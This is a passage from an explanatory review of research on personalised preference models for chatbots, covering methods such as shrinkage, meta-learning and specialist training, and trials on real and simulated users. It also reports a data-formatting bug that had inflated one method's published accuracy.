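With an assumed spread of 0.5, the threshold is 9.9, so the estimate changes sign after 10 comparisons. With a spread of 1, it changes sign after 3. A mildly opposed user with a true weight of −0.2 would need 50 comparisons with the narrower spread and 13 with the wider one.

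The assumed spread determines how unusual the user seems. With a spread of 0.5, only about one user in 1,700 has a weight of −1 or lower, so the model treats contrary choices as noise. With a spread of 1, about one user in 19 has a weight that low.

These thresholds describe the average result. Choices are noisy, so with an assumed spread of 0.5, only about half of users with a true weight of −1 have a negative estimate after 10 comparisons. The table gives the chance that the estimate has the right sign for an opposed user (true weight −1) and for a typical one (true weight 0.62).

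| Comparisons | Spread 0.5: opposed | Spread 0.5: typical | Spread 1: opposed | Spread 1: typical | Shrinkage to zero: opposed | Shrinkage to zero: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | almost 100% | 56% | 89% | 81% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% | 88% | 92% | 94% | 84% |
| 20 | 87% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 99% | 92% |
| 40 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% | almost 100% | 98% |

The last two columns correspond to Shenfeld and colleagues' choice to shrink weights towards zero instead of towards the population average. This reduces the size of an estimate but never changes its sign. Opposed users benefit, but after three comparisons the model has the wrong sign for 30% of typical users, whom the population model would have served well.

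Developers usually set the spread indirectly, by penalising large personal deviations. A stronger penalty is equivalent to a narrower spread. If they choose the penalty that gives the best average accuracy, the choice will mostly reflect typical users. It is better to estimate the spread of each weight from the joint fit, then check separately how the penalty affects users for whom the population model is least accurate.

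If users fall into separate groups, the developer can replace the single bell curve with a mixture. Suppose 90% of users have weights around 0.8 and 10% have weights around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The overall average is again 0.62. For a user whose ten comparisons point to −1, the mixture estimates −0.64, while a single bell curve with the same mean and overall spread estimates −0.17. But for a user whose comparisons point to −0.1, halfway between the groups, the mixture estimates +0.49 and the bell curve +0.27. Because the mixture pulls people in the middle towards the majority, it would be a poor choice for the continuous spread that Higashi found in judgments of art.

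*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture, with one component for each typical taste the model learns. The final weights are still non-negative and add up to 1, so Karl needs one of the learned tastes to be close to his. The method also estimates how uncertain the model is about each user, but every extra comparison lowers this estimate, even one that contradicts the others. The system could therefore be too confident about a user who chooses inconsistently.

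### Choosing informative questions

Users need to make fewer comparisons if the comparisons are chosen well. After each choice, Shenfeld and colleagues' program calculates which combination of the user's weights is still the most uncertain. It then has a language model write two answers that differ mainly in that respect. If a user has compared only long and short answers of equal bluntness, the next two answers should have the same length and differ in bluntness. In the researchers' tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

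They also tried the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The program used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's usual response and the other was a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. They did not compare these versions with answers adapted to somebody else's weights or to the average volunteer's, so some of the preference could come from changes most people would like.

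Pairs on which the population model is confident are the most useful for finding out whether a user is reversed. When the scores differ by 2, each choice of the lower-scored option multiplies the odds that the user's weights are exactly opposite by about 7.4. When the scores differ by 0.5, each such choice multiplies the odds by only 1.6. If the user initially has a 10% chance of being reversed and the only alternative is that they share the consensus, raising the probability above 90% takes three such choices in a row with the confident pairs and nine with the closer pairs.

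### Training for users the model serves badly

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train a model's starting weights so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt them. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, divides each training user's comparisons into two sets. In an inner loop, the program begins with the shared starting weights and takes a few steps to fit one set:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the penalty

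An outer loop measures how well the adapted weights predict the other set, then changes the starting weights and the shared scores so that adaptation works better next time.

The step size has an effect similar to that of the assumed spread in shrinkage. Suppose the starting weight is 0.62 and a user makes three choices against the consensus, on pairs that differ by one unit of the feature. With a step size of 0.5, the first step takes the weight to −0.36. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes negative only at the fourth step. If the program stops after three steps, it still ranks answers in the majority's order for a user who has never agreed with the majority.

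To help unusual users, the outer loop gives more influence to users whose choices the adapted model predicts badly. Cai and colleagues report that the method beats earlier ones when comparisons are scarce and is more reliable across users. But it can also favour people who choose at random. In the 80/20 example, the population model's average penalty is 1.24 for a minority user and 0.82 for a random chooser. Once the model has learned the minority's taste, the minority user's penalty falls to 0.33, but no model can get below 0.69 for the random chooser. The random chooser then has more influence on training, even though the model can't learn anything from those choices. Having users repeat some comparisons would help a developer identify random choosers and limit their influence.

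*PAFO* describes a method that first trains a specialist for each group of users and then combines the specialists in one model. The developer trains a personal model on everyone's data, which mostly reflects the majority, and makes a copy for each minority group that trains further on that group's comparisons. A final model starts from one of the minority specialists and learns from all users by minimising

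total penalty = α × penalty on the actual choices + (1 − α) × penalty for differing from the specialist

For each comparison, the target is the probability that the specialist for that user's group gives. In the 80/20 example, a minority user's specialist would give the concise answer a probability near 0.1, whereas a pooled model gives 0.74. The final model receives the user's identity and past choices but not the group label, so the developer needs group labels only during training.

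The table shows results on DSP, a dataset with common and rare preference styles.

| Model | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy for majority |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimisation, which predicts from earlier choices | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Method of Li and colleagues, which learns a representation of each user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
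| Extra weight on minority data | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| *PAFO* | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The pooled model reversed the minority's judgments, and two of the personal models did hardly any better. A model can therefore receive information about individual users and still apply the majority's taste to everyone. Li and colleagues' method already achieved most of the improvement, and specialist training added about five points. Giving minority data extra weight helped the minority almost as much but lowered the majority's accuracy by about two points. On another dataset, Personal-LLM, the new method raised accuracy from 57% to 75% for the minority and from 88% to 91% for the majority.

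Group labels are hard to get in practice because a developer often doesn't know in advance who holds the minority taste. The developer could first sort users by which of several models best predicts their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, but sorting errors would then affect the specialist models.

### Departing from the population model only on evidence

The population model is the safest starting point for a new user, because most users agree with its judgments. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal deviations to five comparisons from each of 60 people outside their training data, predictions were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than with the population weights alone. Chen and colleagues also suggest starting new users from the average of existing ones.

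The developer can depart from the population model in stages, because it is less harmful to stop using a score than to reverse it by mistake. A user who shares the consensus loses the benefit of selection if the system stops selecting answers by the score, and loses about twice as much if the system reverses the score, because the selected answers are then as far below average as they were above it.

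In the shrinkage example with a spread of 1, three comparisons that point to a weight of −1 make the estimate negative, but the probability that the user is opposed is only 54%. The system should then stop selecting answers by that feature, but not yet use the negative weight. After 14 such comparisons, the probability is 91%, which is high enough to try the negative weight on new prompts.

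## What trials of personal models have found

Personal models predict simulated users' preferences much better than a population model does, but most of that advantage has disappeared in tests on real people. In the clearest negative result, Eldagla and colleagues found that adding personal weights to shared ones produced no measurable improvement on either PRISM or Community Alignment.

### No gain from personal weights

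Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into shared weights and a personal deviation. The weights apply to 1 to 20 shared scores, which the program learns from the comparisons together with the weights. One penalty keeps the shared weights small and another keeps the deviations small, so the researchers can shrink the deviations without shrinking the shared weights. After fitting, they set every deviation to zero and check how much accuracy changes on conversation turns that the program hasn't seen.

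The main test used 200 users from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. On both datasets, a user's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another randomly chosen user's weights did.

The result held under several checks. Removing the penalty on deviations didn't change it, so shrinkage wasn't hiding a real effect. Restricting the test to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't change it either. When the program fitted deviations to 50 comparisons from each of 60 new users, its predictions were still half a point worse than with the shared weights alone.

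Predictions made with the shared weights were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the pretrained preference model that supplied the features. The improvement was just as large for new users.

With only one shared score, a user's deviation can change the ranking of answers only by making the total weight negative, which reverses every judgment. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits (200 users, fitted five times each). The deviations changed overall accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points in this version too. That is an average of about 5 points per reversed fit, so the population model must have been right about half the time for these users. Reversing the scores would have improved predictions far more for people like Karl, so these users look more like Ines, or like people whose choices were too noisy to classify.

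### Planting a difference to see if the method finds it

A null result could also mean that the method can't detect personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, 60 simulated users judged the same pool of answers, each liking some of ten features and disliking others. On one split of the data, a shared model was right 52% of the time, compared with 91% for personal weights.

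The second control used the real answers from PRISM. The researchers chose one direction in the space of features and removed any existing preference along it. They then gave two groups of users opposite artificial preferences along that direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preferences to 83% with them. PRISM therefore has enough data per user to reveal a simple, strong disagreement between users.

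However, the planted preference was very strong, at half the size of the typical difference between two answers. The features consist of 4,096 numbers, so if real differences were spread evenly over all directions, any one direction would carry about 1/64 of the total. The planted preference was about 32 times that. The published results include a stronger planted preference but no weaker one, so they don't show how small a difference the method could have found.

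About 135 of a typical Community Alignment user's 225 pairs went into training. The break-even rule suggests that this is enough to justify eight personal weights for a user whose distance from the consensus is more than about 0.5. But each choice among four answers produced three pairs, and if those three contain little more information than a single comparison, the threshold rises to about 0.8. Karl, at a distance of 2.2, would still be well above it, and Tom, at 0.9, just above it.

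An average can also hide gains for a small group. Suppose 2% of users are reversed, and a personal model raises its accuracy for them from 40% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points, but this gain would be cancelled if noisier weights lowered accuracy for everyone else by 0.4 points. Eldagla and colleagues say that their result concerns what this method can recover from these features and data, and that weaker individual preferences may exist.

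### A formatting fault that looked like personalisation

The same paper explains why Bose and colleagues had earlier reported much higher accuracies for LoRe, the design with non-negative weights. The code they released stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could identify the rejected answer from the brackets alone, without learning anything about preferences.

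The test data had the same fault, so testing on held-out comparisons didn't expose it. Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers identically, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the pretrained preference model's. They report that Bose and colleagues confirmed privately that the fault had affected the published figures. The released code also mistakenly took its reference point from an internal layer of the pretrained model instead of the layer that produces the scores.

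An accuracy of 98% should have raised suspicion anyway. In the study where people judged the same pairs again after three days, they changed their answers often enough that even a perfect model would have been right only about 80% of the time.

With both faults corrected, LoRe still did worse than the pretrained model on Community Alignment when it used five or more shared scores. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data.

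### Simulated users with strong disagreements

Barreto and colleagues report clear gains from personal models in tests on simulated users, who either like or dislike each of 13 features. These users always pick the answer with the higher total across these features, so their choices contain no noise. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 users whose choices it hadn't seen.

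The personal model became more accurate when more raters labelled the training data, as the theory predicts. The researchers also varied how alike the users were by changing the probability that a user likes any given feature. As tastes diverged, the population model became much less accurate, while the personal model stayed almost as accurate as before if it had 32 or more learned features. The personal model needed about 30 comparisons from a new user to work well, and with 10 it was correct about 70% of the time.

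These populations can contain far more opposition than anyone has measured in real people. If users like each feature with probability 0.8, fewer than 1% dislike more features than they like. The share rises to 23% at a probability of 0.6 and to half at 0.5. If the features vary equally and independently, a single preference model reverses these users' judgments. The highest credible share in Higashi's data was just under 10%, for artworks.

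In this study, Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the features that an ordinary population model had learned. This did no better than the population model itself. Training on pooled choices seems to have removed the information that distinguished one user from another, and new weights couldn't restore it. This may help explain the null result on real users. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's past choices in the prompt.

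For a test closer to real preferences, the researchers used published preference models as the users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Developers had trained these models on human choices, but each represents the average of many people. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons from the model left out of training, the personal model matched or beat the population model in most cases. The researchers suspect that real individuals would have shown a larger advantage, because averaging smooths out differences in taste. The results on PRISM and Community Alignment don't support that so far.

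### Eight methods on three datasets

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. Only TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries, has real raters, and the researchers used just the five who had contributed the most judgments.

| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs on which at least 30% of users opposed the majority | How often each user matched the majority |
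|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposed instructions | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 real annotators | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 preference models | 16% | 33–93% |

Personal models helped most on P-SOUPS, which was designed so that users would disagree on nearly every pair. On TL;DR, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, probably because the five annotators mostly agreed, which left little for a personal model to add. A lack of data can't explain the result, since each annotator supplied about 36,000 comparisons.

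Training a separate preference model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method overall, which Li and colleagues designed to learn from all users together, improved on it by up to 6%. But this method did worse than a separate model for the one clearly reversed user, a preference model in Personal-LLM that matched the majority only 33% of the time. The separate model worked for this user, while Li and colleagues' method only partly captured the user's taste and the pooled model failed.

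Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects. They took a preference model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on individual users' choices, and retested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with agreed answers. Scores fell by up to 20% after training on the two simulated datasets, but stayed largely stable after training on TL;DR. The losses probably occurred because training a whole model on one narrow set of tastes overwrites other things it has learned. If so, a design that changes only a few personal weights and keeps the weights on safety and accuracy the same for everyone should be less vulnerable, but this study didn't test that.

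### Other people's writing as a bad example

Some researchers skip comparisons and train a language model directly on what a user has written. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with real people's past writing, including news headlines, product reviews and scientific abstracts. Their method, C-BPO, treats the user's texts as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones.

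Taken literally, this assumes that every user is opposed to everyone else on everything. But other people's reviews are also grammatical and about the product, and training against them would teach the model to avoid those qualities too. C-BPO corrects for this with a number α between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much other people's texts have in common with the user's:

total penalty = penalty for own texts as good examples + max(0, penalty for others' texts as bad examples − α × penalty for own texts as bad examples) / (1 − α)

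The idea is that a share α of other people's texts resembles the user's own, and only the rest should count as bad examples. Suppose α is 0.6, and the average penalty for treating texts as bad is 0.9 for other people's texts and 1.1 for the user's own. Subtracting 0.6 × 1.1 from 0.9 leaves 0.24. Dividing that by 0.4, the share of other people's texts that are different, gives an average penalty of 0.6 for those texts.

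The researchers scored each generated text from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the text the user had written.

| Task | User's own texts only | Others' texts as bad examples, uncorrected | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Titles of papers | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

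Using other people's texts made the results slightly worse on every task without the correction, but improved them by 0.01 to 0.03 with it. The gain was largest when the other people's histories were very different from the user's. Ma and colleagues call this the "Unique" condition, but the label describes the people chosen for comparison, so the result doesn't show that users with unusual tastes benefit most.

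No user rated any of these texts. The measure also rewards imitation, but people don't necessarily want a chatbot to write the way they do. Karl might write long, polite reviews and still want short, blunt answers.

### Predicting individual annotators

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could imitate a particular person's judgments. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing answer A, answer B or neutral. The model received up to eight of one annotator's earlier judgments and predicted new ones. In some versions it also received a transcript of the annotator explaining each choice afterwards, or a log of their mouse movements.

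| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% |
| Language model without examples | 45% | 50% |
| Each person's most frequent choice, every time | about 50% | about 47% |
| Language model with examples, average of 64 set-ups | 48% | 51% |
| Recommended set-up, with eight explained examples | 58% | 56% |
| Majority label of three annotators | about 80% | about 77% |

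The examples did contain some personal information, since predictions were 3 to 4 points more accurate with examples from the right person than with examples from somebody else. But on average the method did no better, within the margin of error, than always predicting the person's most frequent choice. The recommended set-up did better, although the researchers selected it from 64 after seeing the results.

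The majority label has an unfair advantage because it includes the vote of the person it is supposed to predict. Even if three annotators chose at random, when there was a majority, each would match it 71% of the time. There is also no majority label for an answer that nobody has judged.

In about a fifth of judgments, the annotator disagreed with the majority. These are a fairer test of personal prediction, because the majority label is always wrong in these cases. The language model was right on 37% of them for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, only slightly better than a random guess among three options. It also did worst for annotators who often disagreed with the others, the people a personal model is meant to help.

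Much of the gain from examples probably came from the neutral option. Annotators chose it for 44% of harmlessness judgments, but the language models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time without examples and 10% to 20% of the time with them. Given their overall accuracy, the models without examples must have agreed with annotators who preferred one of the answers nearly 80% of the time on harmlessness and about 70% on helpfulness. Most of their errors therefore came from choosing an answer when the annotator had no preference, and few from picking the opposite answer.

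### Whether better predictions produce better answers

Even an accurate personal model is useful only if it improves what the user reads. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accurate models do this in reward-guided decoding. The program chooses each word by adding the personal model's score for each candidate to the language model's probability for it, then picking the candidate with the highest total.

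They first checked pairwise accuracy, the usual measure. On PRISM's real users, the population model was right 64.5% of the time for people outside the training data. All seven personal models did worse, scoring between 49.1% and 62.7%. Each new user had supplied only about 15 comparisons. On a set of Reddit summaries with two contrasting styles, two personal models scored 87% and 83%, against 74% for the population model. This seems to be the long-or-short task on which Chen and colleagues tested PAL.

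High accuracy on whole answers didn't reliably carry over to decoding. One personal model judged the Reddit summaries correctly 77% of the time, but the combined score used for decoding was right only 50% to 55% of the time. The language model's own probabilities, without any preference model, were right 62% to 65% of the time. Most preference models learn from complete answers, so their scores for half-finished ones may mean little.

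To test the answers themselves, Rezk and colleagues had language models write titles for scientific abstracts and scored each title from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the author's real title. The table shows the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | – | 45.5 |
| Population model | 85% | 46.0 |
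| LoRe | 66% | 46.0 |
| Author's past examples in the prompt, chosen for similarity | – | 48.9 |

A 19-point gap in accuracy made no difference to the titles. But the accuracy test paired each real title with the title of a similar paper, so a model could often pick the right one by matching it to the abstract. The test may have measured understanding of the topic more than knowledge of the author's taste, which would explain why a model with no information about the author was right 85% of the time.

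The population model scored the titles produced with its help above those written without it 99.9% of the time, although the overlap with the real titles had barely changed. A developer who evaluates a personal model by its own scores would likewise overestimate the improvement. Putting past examples in the prompt worked best for the two larger language models, but with the smallest, which had half a billion parameters, it was slightly worse than using no personal information.

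These results don't apply directly to best-of-n, where the preference model scores only complete answers. Rezk and colleagues excluded that method because generating many answers takes too long. When Barreto and colleagues used it, the answers their personal model selected beat the population model's choices more often as the number of candidates grew. However, they judged the answers by the known tastes of simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues asked real volunteers, but didn't compare those answers with ones adapted for somebody else. None of these trials shows that real people prefer answers because a personal model has learned their taste.

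### Why the results conflict

The biggest reason the trials conflict is that some used simulated users who were designed to have opposed tastes. Personal models did best on those datasets, and their advantage grew with the amount of opposition. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, so ten of their choices contain more information than ten from a person. With real users, as in TL;DR, even tens of thousands of comparisons per person brought little benefit. But five prolific annotators of Reddit summaries are a poor sample of chatbot users, and Higashi's art raters show that real people do have opposed tastes, at least when judging art.

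Lack of data is a good explanation for why PRISM users gained nothing from personal models. Fifteen comparisons are enough to detect a strong, simple difference like the planted one, but not to estimate several moderate weights. The explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where users with more than 250 pairs also gained nothing. However, those pairs came from only about 80 choices or slightly more.

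The answers people compare may also not reveal their disagreements. If one answer is plainly better, Marta and Karl will both choose it. Barreto and colleagues removed such pairs when they used preference models in place of users, and Eldagla and colleagues dropped pairs about which their simulated users were nearly indifferent. Nobody filtered the real data this way. Still, Community Alignment includes many answers meant to represent different values, and personal weights didn't help there.

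Weak features could explain that. Eldagla and colleagues took all their features from one pretrained preference model. Those features may have lost the distinctions on which users disagree, as the population model's features apparently had in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. Eldagla and colleagues can't rule this out with their controls, because they planted the artificial tastes in those same features. However, Dong and colleagues retrained whole models for each user and still found little to gain on TL;DR, so better features won't help where people largely agree.

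Answer length could help separate these explanations. In Community Alignment, users chose the longer answer 50.8% of the time, which could mean that they don't care about length or that about half prefer long answers and half prefer short ones. A researcher could fit a single weight on word count for each user and check whether its sign predicts that user's later choices. This test doesn't depend on a pretrained model's features, and fitting one weight takes far fewer comparisons than fitting eight. If the sign does predict later choices, the earlier null result is probably due to the features or the number of weights. If it doesn't, Community Alignment contains little opposition between users to find, at least about length.
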